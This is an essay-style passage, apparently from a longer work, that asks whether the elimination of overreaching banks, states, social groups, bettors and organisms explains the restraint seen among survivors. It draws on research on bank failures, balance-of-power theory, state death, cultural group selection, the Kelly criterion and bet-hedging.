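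Overreaching may hurt a firm without destroying it. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018), cited in the review by Correia and colleagues, found that fast-growing banks went on to have lower share returns between 1973 and 2014. Shareholders earned less but the banks usually survived, so the lower returns could make banks more careful only if somebody learned from them.

### When the overconfident end up richer

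Cautious investors don't always do best in financial markets, even in the long run. Economists once argued that investors who misjudge risk would lose their money to those who judge it correctly and disappear from the market. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann challenged this in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991). In their model, some noise traders (people who trade on mistaken beliefs) underestimate how much the price of a risky asset fluctuates, so they hold more of it than they would if they judged correctly. These traders can earn more on average than equally cautious investors with accurate beliefs, and can be almost certain to own most of the wealth eventually.

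A standard approximation for the growth of invested money shows how this can happen. Let x be the fraction of an investor's wealth in shares, m the average return on shares above a safe interest rate, and s the standard deviation of that return. The long-run growth of the investor's wealth, above the safe rate, is roughly

xm − x²s²/2

The first term is the reward for risk. The second is a cost of fluctuation, which arises because a fall of 50% takes a rise of 100% to make good. With m at 6% and s at 20%, the results are:

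| Fraction of wealth in shares | Long-run growth above the safe rate, per year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 4.0% |
| 150% (with borrowed money) | 4.5% |
| 300% | 0% |
| 400% | −8.0% |

An investor who dislikes risk to an ordinary degree might choose 50%. Another with the same tastes, who wrongly believes that the variance (s²) is half its true size, would choose 100%. After fifty years the second would typically be about twice as rich as the first. The first made no mistake, since he prefers smaller swings in his wealth and accepts lower growth in return, but people like him gradually hold a smaller share of the population's wealth.

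The cautious investor never disappears, so this differs from elimination by bankruptcy and is closer to the case in which overreaching units survive and grow faster. The outcome also depends on the size of the error. Someone who underestimated the variance by a factor of eight would choose 400% and be ruined. The 1991 result also assumes that the noise traders don't move prices. If enough of them bid up the risky asset, its future return would fall, and so would their advantage.

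By the definition used here, an investor with all his money in shares and no debts is hardly overreaching, because a bad year won't wipe him out. A bad year could wipe out a bank with thirty dollars of loans for each dollar of its own, and the bank can't sell its loans quickly when prices start to fall. The model is therefore a better guide to investment funds than to banks. For both, it suggests that the most restrained may lose ground to the moderately bold, so the survivors that dominate an industry may not be its most careful.

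### Rescues and deposit insurance

Rescuing firms that would have failed also weakens elimination, but rescues that save sound firms and let insolvent ones fail make it more accurate. Before the United States had deposit insurance, banks sometimes supported one another through clearing houses, associations that settled payments among their members. Shareholders also put in new capital, and banks suspended withdrawals until a panic passed. Correia and colleagues argue that these measures kept runs from destroying sound banks.

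Deposit insurance protects banks less selectively. Since 1934 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has guaranteed deposits up to a limit, so most depositors have little reason to leave a troubled bank. In the half-century before the guarantee, failing banks lost about 14% of their deposits just before failure, compared with about 2.5% since 1993. In the modern data, insured deposits flowed into failing banks during their last five years. A bank that its creditors would once have closed can therefore stay open and may keep lending.

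The decision to close a bank now rests largely with its supervisors, who can be slow. In the 1980s regulators let many troubled banks stay open, until a 1991 law required them to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days unless it raised new capital. Even so, after the 2008 crisis, failures did not peak until 2010. Deposit insurance slowed the closing of weak banks, but depositors had been slow to act before it existed. Nearly half of the banks that failed before insurance had a predicted risk of failure above 20% over three years in the year before they failed, and depositors could have worked this out from public information.

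In 1984 the FDIC went further and protected even the uninsured creditors of Continental Illinois, which led to worries about banks being "too big to fail". Such help can greatly reduce elimination. If rescuers had saved half of the failing overreachers in the example of a thousand units, and none of the restrained ones, the overreachers' hazard would have been 5% instead of 10%. After twenty periods, 65% of the survivors would have been restrained instead of 85%. This assumes that nobody takes more risk because they expect to be rescued. Correia and colleagues think such expectations may be one reason booms before failure have become larger.

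Rescues also distort the record. *Failing Banks* does not count a bank as failed if the FDIC kept it open with financial help, although it would probably have failed without that help. Correia and colleagues report that including these cases doesn't change their findings. But rescues still affect a study of what survivors are like, because they keep banks that overreached in the sample.

A bank's size also affects whether the government rescues it. The 2023 draft cites a large international study in which small banks were substantially more likely to fail during crises, because governments rescued the large ones. Fast growth makes a bank large, so growth that raises the risk of insolvency may also raise the chance of a rescue. A big bank that has survived every crisis since 1984 may have been careful, or its creditors may have correctly expected the government to pay.

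## Does international politics eliminate states that overreach?

When a bank fails, its creditors or supervisors close it. States have no higher authority that could close them, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition still disciplines states, much as it does firms. In his view, neither states nor firms need to be wise, because those that ignore what works will suffer for it.

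Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. States want above all to survive, and no higher authority protects them.
2. Each state's safety therefore depends on how powerful it is compared with its rivals.
3. When one state gains a lot of power, the others feel threatened. They build up their own forces (internal balancing) or form an alliance against it (external balancing).
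4. The more an expanding state succeeds, the more opposition it meets. An attempt at hegemony, meaning domination of the other states in the system, will therefore fail.
5. States that ignore this logic pay for it, sometimes enormously. Those that follow successful practices tend to rise, and the rest "fall by the wayside".

Mearsheimer points out that Waltz relied on selection and explicitly rejected the assumption that states are rational, which many readers have attributed to him. Waltz's theory is therefore a version of the elimination hypothesis.

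But the fifth step combines two processes. A state may disappear, or it may survive and copy its more successful rivals. In the terms of the Price equation, disappearance is elimination and copying is change within units. Waltz himself didn't expect many states to disappear. He noted that their death rate was low compared with that of firms, and said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM.

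### Punishment depends on the other states

Waltz's theory depends on other states punishing the one that overreaches. Mearsheimer objects that if states often act foolishly, the states that are supposed to do the punishing will too. Some will notice the threat too late, some will leave the fighting to others, and some will join the expanding state for a share of the spoils.

Suppose an expanding state has five neighbours, and any four of them could stop it. If each neighbour independently has a 95% chance of joining an alliance against it, the alliance is strong enough 98% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, it is strong enough only 34% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, since a government is more willing to join an alliance that already looks strong. But moderately poor judgment among the neighbours can still make punishment for expansion unreliable.

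Mearsheimer gives two European examples. Between 1862 and 1870, the other great powers failed to balance against Prussia while its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, won three wars and turned it into a much stronger Germany. In the 1930s, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Hitler. An alliance eventually defeated him, but Mearsheimer argues that Germany would have kept much of Europe if it hadn't invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and that it nearly knocked the Soviet Union out of the war that autumn. He also cites three cases of a state achieving hegemony, collected by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera: Rome, the Qin dynasty in ancient China, and the United States in the western hemisphere in the nineteenth century.

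These successes make overreach hard to define. Bismarck attacked two other great powers within five years. If he had lost, historians would probably cite him as a typical case of overreach, but he won, and Waltz admired him as a statesman, though Mearsheimer notes that Waltz praised only his conduct after 1870. If we count an expansion as overreach only when it fails, all overreachers fail by definition. For a fair test, we have to judge the risk by what a government could have known beforehand.

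Mearsheimer also argues that if reckless states are common and allies are unreliable, a prudent state has good reason to become as powerful as it can, and perhaps even to start a war before a rival grows too strong. He suggests that Germany's opponents would have done better to attack it in 1936. In such a world restraint might be dangerous, which is a problem for anyone who expects competition to produce it. Waltz would reply that a state that followed this advice would alarm its neighbours and end up facing an alliance, so the disagreement depends on how often such alliances form in time.

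### Eight state systems, mostly outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence that states balance against an expanding power comes from Europe in the last few centuries, where no state dominated the continent for long. Balance-of-power theory was designed to explain this history, so it is a weak test of whether the theory applies elsewhere. A group of political scientists and historians looked at older and more distant cases. They presented the project in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and in a book with eight case studies, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

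The table uses the periods of the case studies where these have definite dates. The last column gives the well-known course of events.

| State system | Period | What happened to the strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria conquered most of its neighbours, then fell to the Babylonians and Medes |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BC | Persia failed to conquer Greece but remained a great empire until Alexander |
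| Greek states and Rome | Crisis of about 201–200 BC | Rome went on to dominate the Greek world |
| India | About 600–232 BC | The kingdom of Magadha absorbed its rivals; its empire broke up about fifty years after the period ends |
| China | Up to the Qin conquest of 221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals and collapsed some fifteen years later |
| Rome's expansion | Roman Republic | Rome took control of the whole Mediterranean and kept it for centuries |
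| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until the Spanish conquest |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China was dominant for most of the period, and mostly left Korea, Vietnam and Japan to govern themselves |

Kaufman and colleagues report that in their cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and classify a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. By this standard, expansion often succeeded. They conclude that balance is not the normal condition of state systems in general, though modern Europe may be an exception.

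Balancing, in which states ally against a rising power, can fail for several reasons. An alliance protects every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. States also disagree about which power is the threat. If two powers are both trying to dominate, an alliance against one may help the other. A state may side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor, and later be threatened by the distant power as it expands. The expanding state can exploit these problems by offering some opponents rewards to stay out while it attacks the rest.

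Internal balancing can meet resistance at home. Suppose a kingdom's rival has built a more efficient tax system and a larger army. The king would be safer if he copied both, but his nobles would lose their tax exemptions and may prefer to risk conquest by the rival. Whether expansion helps a conqueror survive also depends on how well it can govern the land it takes. If it can tax and recruit there, each conquest makes the next easier. If it spends more on garrisons than it collects, each conquest weakens it.

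The eight cases include spectacular collapses, but Assyria and Qin collapsed only after they had conquered most or all of the states that might have benefited from their mistakes. When Qin fell, some of the old kingdoms briefly reappeared, and then the Han dynasty reunited the country. Such a late collapse does little to make states more restrained, because few restrained rivals are left to take the overreacher's place.

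Persia's defeat in Greece is closer to what Waltz had in mind, since an alliance of weaker states stopped a much larger one. But the alliance did not eliminate Persia, which lost only its western conquests and lasted another century and a half.

Kaufman and colleagues tested whether systems tend towards balance but did not compare how long restrained and expanding states lasted, so their work addresses only part of the question about restraint. Because they deliberately looked outside modern Europe, their eight cases can refute the claim that balance is universal but can't show how often hegemony occurs overall. They also describe how an expanding empire puts pressure on peoples beyond its borders, who may form states of their own to resist it. This process may restore balance in time.

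### Which states have disappeared since 1816?

Even where expansion often succeeds, elimination could favour restraint if expanding states died more often than others. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counts 66 deaths among the 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000. She defines state death as the loss of control over foreign policy to another state, for example through annexation or military occupation. About three-quarters of the deaths were violent, and most of the rest were mergers or break-ups.

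States died often enough for elimination to have had some effect, but Fazal found that geography strongly affected which ones died. The most vulnerable were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and use its territory, and neither can safely trust the other's promise to leave it alone. So each has a reason to seize it first, even if both would prefer it to stay independent.

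Restraint can do little to protect a buffer state from conquest. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them. Korea tried to keep its independence from China, Japan and Russia in the late nineteenth century, but Japan made it a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. If such states disappear while others survive, the survivors may have safer borders without being any more cautious.

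The Austro-Prussian War of 1866 shows that a state's weakness and position can matter more to its survival than its decision to fight. Austria and several smaller German states fought Prussia and lost. Prussia, the expanding state, survived and annexed two of Austria's smaller allies, Hanover and Hesse-Kassel, which lay between its eastern and western provinces. Austria had been Prussia's main opponent, but it survived and lost no land to Prussia, though it had to give up Venetia to Italy.

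Some overreaching states did die. Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay at once in the 1860s and lost a large part of its population, and the victors occupied it for several years. Germany also drops off the standard register of states in 1945, and Japan is absent from 1945 until 1952. All three countries later regained control of their foreign policy, although Germany spent four decades as two states. Many buffer states, including Poland and Korea, also regained independence, so a state's death is less final than a species' extinction.

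Violent state death became rare after 1945. South Vietnam, which North Vietnam conquered in 1975, is one of the few clear cases. Fazal attributes the decline largely to an international norm against conquest, which the United States supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months and restored Kuwait's government. Iraq also survived, and its ruler remained in power for another twelve years.

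Most present-day states became independent after 1945, so few of them have been through a period in which conquerors regularly eliminated states. Their restraint today therefore probably owes little to the elimination of more aggressive states. If a small state has left its neighbours alone since 1960, that may be because it couldn't defeat them, or because it expected the great powers to intervene.

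To test directly whether overreaching states are more likely to die, researchers would need a record of each state's conduct from before its fate was known, similar to the accounts of failed banks. They could measure, for example, how often a state started wars against stronger opponents, or how much of its income it spent on its army. They would then compare states of similar size and location. If they ignored location, which is linked to state death in Fazal's data, they would count a cautious buffer state's death as evidence that caution is dangerous.

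### Do states become safer as they age?

Elimination alone would make the average risk of failure fall as a population ages, as in the example of the thousand units, and young banks do fail more often than old ones. Marten Scheffer and colleagues found the reverse among hundreds of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), using survival analysis, a statistical method for studying the lifespans of organisms and machines. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

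Elimination may still have been at work, because ageing and elimination affect the average in opposite directions. For a group of states founded at the same time, over a short period:

change in average hazard ≈ average change in each state's own hazard − variance of the hazards

The second term is the effect of elimination, which lowers the average hazard faster when states differ more in risk. If half the states have a hazard of 2% and half have 10%, the variance is 0.0016, so elimination lowers the average hazard by about 0.16 percentage points in the first period. The average can still rise, but only if the typical state's own hazard rises faster than that.

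Scheffer's result counts against the idea that old states are mostly the safe ones left after the reckless ones had gone. Most states in the sample must have become more vulnerable with age, by enough to outweigh any such effect. The levelling off of risk after two centuries could mean that deterioration slows down, or that the states that deteriorate fastest have mostly gone by then, which offsets the deterioration of the rest. The overall curve fits both explanations.

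Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the growing vulnerability, including environmental damage, rising inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the many to benefit a few. They did not test these causes directly, but some resemble overreach that builds up slowly. A ruling class that takes a little more from the peasants in each generation may cause no crisis for a hundred years, and then find that nobody will defend the state against an invader. In that case, overreach would be something that many states develop over time rather than a fixed trait of one kind of state.

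If every new state starts out fairly restrained and becomes more extractive as it ages, elimination would be much less effective, because the differences between states would not last. Removing old states would make room for new ones that would become extractive in turn. At any given moment some states would be restrained, mostly because they are young.

Records of premodern states are incomplete. A kingdom that lasted five years may have left no inscriptions, in which case the data understate the risk to very young states. Historians also have to decide when a state has ended. If a new dynasty takes over the same officials, taxes and borders, one historian may count a single old state and another may count two younger ones. Both problems make the shape of the curve uncertain, particularly at the start.

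### A thousand years to spread one custom

Elimination has the best chance of working where societies are small, numerous and often at war. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied such societies in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), using anthropologists' reports on local groups in several parts of New Guinea. The reports cover periods before or shortly after colonial governments suppressed warfare. Between about 2% and 31% of the groups disappeared per generation.

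When a defeated group broke up, most of its members usually survived and fled to relatives or allies elsewhere. Refugees who keep their customs carry them to the new place, so eliminating groups changes customs only if the refugees adopt those of their hosts and a successful group settles the empty land or splits in two.

Soltis and colleagues estimated that a custom which helps groups survive would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose only groups without the custom disappear, and daughter groups with the same mix of customs as the survivors replace them. If a fraction e of the groups without the custom disappears each generation, the odds that a group has the custom rise by a factor of 1/(1 − e). The table shows how long the custom takes to spread from 10% of groups to 90%, assuming 25-year generations.

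| Groups without the custom that disappear per generation | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 218 | About 5,400 |
| 10% | 42 | About 1,000 |
| 20% | 20 | About 500 |
| 30% | 12 | About 300 |

These times are minimums for any given rate, because the calculation assumes that groups with the custom never disappear. If 8% of them disappeared each generation, compared with 10% of groups without the custom, it would take about 200 generations, or 5,000 years.

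Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, give some reason to think that differences between groups can last that long. They note that peoples with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions, and that for most of human history, unlike today, institutions changed too slowly for individuals to notice. A process that takes a thousand years may therefore have shaped old customs such as marriage rules or the duty to avenge relatives, but it is too slow to keep up with the changes in weapons, trade and government over the last two centuries.

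A group can survive wars without being restrained towards its neighbours. Richerson and colleagues cite Charles Darwin's suggestion that a tribe with many loyal, obedient and courageous members would be "victorious over most other tribes". Such members hold back with each other, but together they are more dangerous to everyone else. In the nineteenth century the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, could organise larger raids than the neighbouring Dinka. This helped them expand their territory about fourfold, mostly at the Dinka's expense, and they absorbed many of the people they defeated.

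Warfare between groups can still favour one kind of restraint towards outsiders, namely not provoking several stronger neighbours at once. But the New Guinea figures measure how often groups disappeared, not how many had provoked the wars that destroyed them. Some may have been aggressive, while others may have been small or weakened by disease or an internal quarrel.

### Losing the empire and keeping the state

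If overreach seldom eliminates a state, the state can still change its policy. Jack Snyder studied when states do this in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He compared Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and asked why great powers keep expanding after it starts to make them less safe.

Snyder explained overreach mainly by domestic politics. In what he called a cartelised political system, a few concentrated interests share power, and each wants something that most of the country will have to pay for. They get it by supporting each other's demands. In Germany before 1914, landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which antagonised Russia, while the navy and heavy industry wanted a fleet, which antagonised Britain. The army wanted plans for a quick offensive, which threatened France. Perhaps no single group wanted to face all three powers at once, but their bargain set Germany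 against all of them. To justify it, the groups promoted what Snyder called strategic myths, such as the idea that opponents would back down if Germany was tough enough.

As Mearsheimer summarises Snyder's argument, selfish groups can usually win support for their bad ideas in cartelised systems but have trouble in democracies, where the voters who pay for an expansion can remove the politicians who support it. Snyder found that Britain and the United States also overexpanded at times, but were better able to recognise the cost and pull back, as the United States eventually did in Vietnam. Germany and Japan kept going until they were defeated. Snyder thus explains restraint by a feature of the state itself, but only some states have that feature, so his explanation does not support the idea that capable states in general tend to hold back.

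Five countries are too few to settle the question, and Snyder chose them because they were great powers whose expansion needed explaining. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent used a more systematic set of cases, 18 occasions since 1870 when a great power fell in the ranking of economic output. The declining power cut its commitments, a policy called retrenchment, in between 11 and 15 of these cases, depending on how the doubtful ones are classified. Six of the 15 regained their former rank, while none of the powers that did not retrench recovered theirs.

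Before the First World War, for example, Britain stopped trying to match American naval power in the western hemisphere, made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904. These agreements allowed it to concentrate its fleet closer to home as Germany built up its navy. In *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), MacDonald and Parent extended the study and argued that retrenchment seldom makes a declining power an easy target for its rivals.

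Their evidence shows that great powers can become more restrained without other states having to disappear first. It is more doubtful that it shows a tendency to hold back, because a declining power has fewer resources than before, and cutting commitments only to match them isn't restraint. A state that limited itself while it was rising and faced little opposition would be stronger evidence of an internal tendency. The comparison of recovery rates is also weaker than it looks, because very few powers failed to retrench, and those few may have been in deeper trouble from the start.

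How much of a rise in restraint is due to elimination depends on whether we count states or governments. Suppose three of ten states have overreaching governments. Two of the three lose wars, and the victors install restrained governments in both. The share of restrained states rises from 70% to 90%, entirely through change within states, since all ten still exist. If we count governments instead, eight of the original ten remain, and seven of those (87.5%) are restrained. Elimination then accounts for 17.5 percentage points of the rise, and the two new governments account for the other 2.5.

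The same ambiguity arises with the four attempts at regional hegemony that Mearsheimer lists: Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany. All four regimes fell after military defeat, but France, Germany and Japan still exist. Waltz's argument fits these cases badly if it is about states. It fits reasonably well if it is about regimes, although a list of famous attempts tends to leave out quieter expansions that succeeded. Germany also started a second such war within 21 years of losing the first in 1918, so states did not reliably learn restraint from defeat either.

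Among the states that disappeared after 1816, weak or badly located ones seem to have been more common than ones that overreached. This is much less certain for ancient states and the groups of New Guinea, because the studies of how long they lasted did not record how much risk each had taken. A large state that has survived for centuries may well have made several disastrous attempts at conquest under governments that no longer exist.

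## Can elimination leave behind a real disposition to hold back?

Elimination and an internal tendency are rival explanations of why survivors as a group are restrained, but both may apply to a single survivor. Suppose several dynasties ruled a region, and only one taught its heirs never to fight two neighbours at once. The others overreached and lost their thrones. The surviving dynasty's present king refuses a second war because his parents raised him to. He would refuse even if no other dynasty had fallen, so his restraint is a real internal tendency. Elimination explains why the only king left is one who has it.

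Elimination can leave real restraint behind wherever species, firms or states differ in a lasting tendency to hold back and pass that tendency on. The survivors' descendants will then probably hold back too, at least from the dangers that eliminated the others.

### Staking a fifth or staking half

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor can stake any share of his wealth on heads at even money. If he always stakes half, his expected wealth rises by 10% a bet, because 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. But in ten bets he will typically win six and lose four, which multiplies his wealth by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.71, a loss of about 3% a bet. Expected wealth rises only because a few lucky bettors become extremely rich.

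For a stake f, typical wealth is multiplied at each bet by

(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

This is largest when f is 20%. For even-money bets, the best stake is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in the 1950s.

| Share staked | Expected growth per bet | Typical growth per bet | Typical result of 100 bets, starting with $100 |
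|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $750 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | $3 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | $0 |

Now suppose a thousand bettors each play 100 times with a coin of their own. Half learned from their parents to stake a fifth, and the rest learned to stake half. Anyone who ends with less than they started with drops out. About 82% of the first group and 24% of the second remain, so about 77% of the survivors stake a fifth. Elimination produced that majority, but those bettors are also cautious themselves, and would still stake a fifth at a table where nobody has ever gone broke.

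Her restraint is compatible with great ambition, because staking a fifth of her money on each bet is typically the fastest way for her to get rich.

The rule doesn't seem to come naturally, even to people with financial training. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. They knew the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, and they could keep what they won, up to $250. In simulations, players who always staked the same 10–20% of their money had about a 95% chance of reaching that limit. Only 21% of the actual players reached it or came close, and 28% went bust. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip.

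Many players swung between betting too little and betting too much, though the average stake of 15% sounds prudent. Haghani and Dewey found no sign that players improved during the game. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it did not seem to help two of them.

This is some evidence against the idea that capable agents hold back by nature, but the stakes in the game were small. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan 2016) showed that staking far more than a fifth can be rational for someone who has other wealth. A young banker who loses $25 can still pay the rent, so betting it all doesn't endanger him and isn't overreach as defined here.

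### Seeds that stay in the ground

A plant can follow a rule like the bettor's without calculating anything. Imagine an annual desert plant in a place where half the years are wet. A seed that germinates in a wet year leaves five new seeds, and one that germinates in a dry year leaves none. A seed that stays dormant survives to the next year.

If all of a line's seeds germinate at once, the line averages 2.5 new seeds for each old one, but the first dry year wipes it out. If only three-eighths of them germinate each year, the line multiplies by 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.625 in a dry one, so it typically grows by 25% a year, the highest rate any fraction gives. The calculation is the same as for the bettor, with a coin that lands heads half the time and pays four to one.

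Biologists call this bet-hedging, a strategy that reduces the variation in reproductive success but usually also lowers the average. The imaginary plant's dormancy would also pass the test for an internal tendency, because about five in eight seeds would still not germinate if a botanist watered them in a greenhouse where no drought had ever killed anything.

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) shows how selection can build such dispositions from arbitrary beginnings. In its model, each individual has a fixed way of choosing between two actions, and its offspring choose in the same way. The individuals do not learn or plan, or even need a nervous system. Suppose one type always takes a sure three offspring, while another takes a gamble that gives two or four with equal probability. Both average three. But if everyone who gambles in a given generation gets the same result, two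 generations of gambling typically multiply the line by 2 × 4 = 8, while two generations of the safe choice multiply it by 9. Starting from equal numbers, the gamblers would typically be down to about 24% of the population after twenty generations and 0.3% after a hundred. The remaining type is risk-averse, meaning it accepts a gamble only if the gamble yields more offspring on average than the safe choice.

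### When everyone loses at once

The gamblers fall behind only because they all lose in the same generations. If each gambled separately, about half would have two offspring and half would have four in every generation, and a large population of gamblers would grow as fast as the cautious type.

Heavy losses alone are not enough to build caution. One type of organism might gamble, having seven offspring or none with equal probability, while a cautious type always has three. If each gambler's result is independent, about half of them leave no descendants in every generation. Yet gamblers average 3.5 offspring, so from equal starting numbers they outnumber the cautious type almost five to one after ten generations. But if one drought or one good season decides the result for all the gamblers, the first bad generation eliminates the whole type.

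Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that selection in a variable environment favours individuals who are less averse to risks of their own than to risks that everyone shares. In the simplest version, individuals have f₁ or f₂ offspring with equal probability, and the long-run growth rates are:

- independent risks: ln((f₁ + f₂)/2)
- shared risks: (ln f₁ + ln f₂)/2

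The second is always lower unless f₁ and f₂ are equal. In Heller and Nehama's summary of the general result, a line grows fastest if its members treat shared risks like the Kelly bettor, who maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and choose the highest average when risks are independent.

There is some evidence that people make this distinction. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) reports laboratory experiments in which people treated a risk differently when they shared it with the others in the room. The experiments support the prediction, but they can't show that selection among distant ancestors is the reason. People might dislike shared losses because they have learned that when everyone loses at once, nobody is left to help.

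Robson and Robalino describe a reply to this theory by the economists Robatto and Szentes, who let births and deaths happen continuously instead of once a generation. If birth and death rates don't depend on age, the difference between shared and independent risks disappears. For example, a line that grows by 1% in half the years and by 5% in the rest ends up almost exactly as large as one that grows by a steady 3%. Later work by Robson and Larry Samuelson found that the difference generally returns when these rates depend on age, though not always in favour of independent risks.

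*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* adds that natural disasters, which cut a population all at once, have to be treated separately from changes in birth and death rates. In the simulations in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history, and population size*, either the cautious or the risk-prone type could win, depending on payoffs, life history and how the next generation is drawn from the last. Elimination can therefore produce caution about risk, but only under some conditions.

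This restraint is also narrower than what a prudent predator would need. The reckless bettor and the seed that germinates too early ruin their own line, but a greedy grazer ruins its neighbours too. In *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) argue that individuals who face the same risks will look like a group under selection even if each acts independently, and that this could account for altruism and cooperation without a separate theory of group selection. But shared risk alone doesn't remove the greedy grazer's advantage over restrained members of its group.

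### Does selection explain the individual survivor?

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether a history of selection helps explain why an individual organism has the traits it does. Elliott Sober held that selection explains why a population consists of individuals with a trait, but that only inheritance and development explain why any one of them has it. Karen Neander argued from 1988 onwards that selection can also help explain an individual's traits.

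In *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, Witteveen (2019) defends Sober with an everyday case. Rose prefers blue eyes, so all her partners have had them. Her preference explains the pattern, but not why her current partner, Thom, has blue eyes rather than brown, since his were blue before she met him.

Sober's argument for organisms, as Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, reconstructs it, runs as follows:

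1. One organism has trait G and leaves two offspring with G. Another has trait B and dies childless, because selection favours G.
2. Selection for G explains why one of the offspring has G and not B only if that same offspring would have had B under selection for B.
3. Under selection for B, the parent with G would have left either no offspring or offspring with G.
4. So the offspring would never have had B, and selection does not explain why it has G and not B.

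The argument assumes that an organism could not have had different parents. Neander's side rejects this, saying that if selection had favoured B, the same individual might have been born to a parent with B. Neander added that the selection must be cumulative and the trait compound. Witteveen replies that nobody on that side has explained which other parents an individual could have had, or how a change in selection would cause it to be born to them.

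Birch grants the assumption about parents but disputes the second step. Suppose a moth is dark because its parents carried a gene for dark colour, and predators ate pale moths so reliably that pale parents would never have bred. If its parents had been pale, the moth wouldn't have existed, so it is false that it would have been pale. The second step then implies that the parents' gene doesn't help to explain the moth's colour, which is absurd.

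Witteveen thinks that objections of this kind misread the question. Asking why a moth is dark and not pale assumes that the moth exists and has one colour or the other, whereas selection affects whether it exists at all. Cheng argues in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* that the two sides have partly been answering different questions, but also that Sober's view does not hold in every case. Cheng's exceptions include symbiosis and gene transfer between unrelated organisms.

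Whether Sober or Neander is right, a history of selection doesn't make a survivor's tendency to hold back any less real. Both sides agree that the survivor has the trait, that it inherited the trait, and that selection made the trait common. They disagree about whether inheritance and development alone explain a single survivor's tendency, as Sober argues, or whether elimination is also part of the explanation, as Neander argues.

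Birch cares about the dispute partly because a biologist could know everything about how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and still wonder why the tongue is so well suited to catching insects. That reason matters here, because a bettor's upbringing explains why she stakes a fifth but not why a fifth is the best stake for this coin. The ruin of earlier bettors explains that fit, whether we describe the fit as a fact about her or about the population she comes from. Knowing her habit is enough to predict what she will do tomorrow, but to predict whether it will protect her, we have to know which coin ruined the others.

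### Inherited, learned or copied

A species, firm or state can come to hold back in three ways. It may inherit restraint from ancestors or founders who survived when others did not. It may learn restraint from a failure that nearly destroyed it. Or it may copy restraint after watching others fail. All three leave a real disposition, but each should lead to different behaviour when conditions change.

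| | Inherited | Learned | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is restrained | Descendants of survivors, even if they have never met the danger | Units that have had a scare of their own | Units that know of a failure and think they know its cause |
| The unit gains more means | The old rule continues, whether or not it still suits | Restraint may relax once the old loss would no longer hurt | Restraint lasts while the units it imitates keep it |
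| A new opportunity appears | No restraint, unless the opportunity resembles an old one | No restraint until the first scare | No restraint until somebody else fails |
| The old danger disappears | Restraint lasts for generations, until bolder lines outgrow the cautious ones | Restraint fades as memories fade or staff leave | Restraint fades when bold units visibly prosper |

If the desert plant's seeds blow into an irrigated field, for example, they inherit a tendency to hold back that no longer helps them. The line still leaves five-eighths of its seeds in the ground each year and multiplies by 2.5. A mutant whose seeds all germinate multiplies by five, so after five years its numbers have grown 32 times as much. An observer would see real restraint in the first year but almost none twenty years later.

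Inherited dispositions have an advantage while conditions stay the same. Robson and Robalino compare two individuals that face the same two options. One is born preferring the better option, and the other learns by trying each option once and then commits to one. The better option gives two offspring two-thirds of the time and one offspring otherwise, and the worse option reverses those chances. Because a single trial of each is unreliable, the learner commits to the worse option a third of the time. It averages about 1.56 offspring after committing, against 1.67 for the individual with the inherited preference. But if the two options swap places, the individual with the inherited preference always chooses the worse one and averages 1.33, while the learner still averages 1.56.

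Selection can also produce flexible dispositions, such as caution that appears only in dry weather. Robson and Robalino note that this works if individuals can see which conditions they are in, and that the genetic mechanism would need repeated exposure to each condition. Such a disposition can't respond to a danger that gives no visible sign or that no ancestor ever met.

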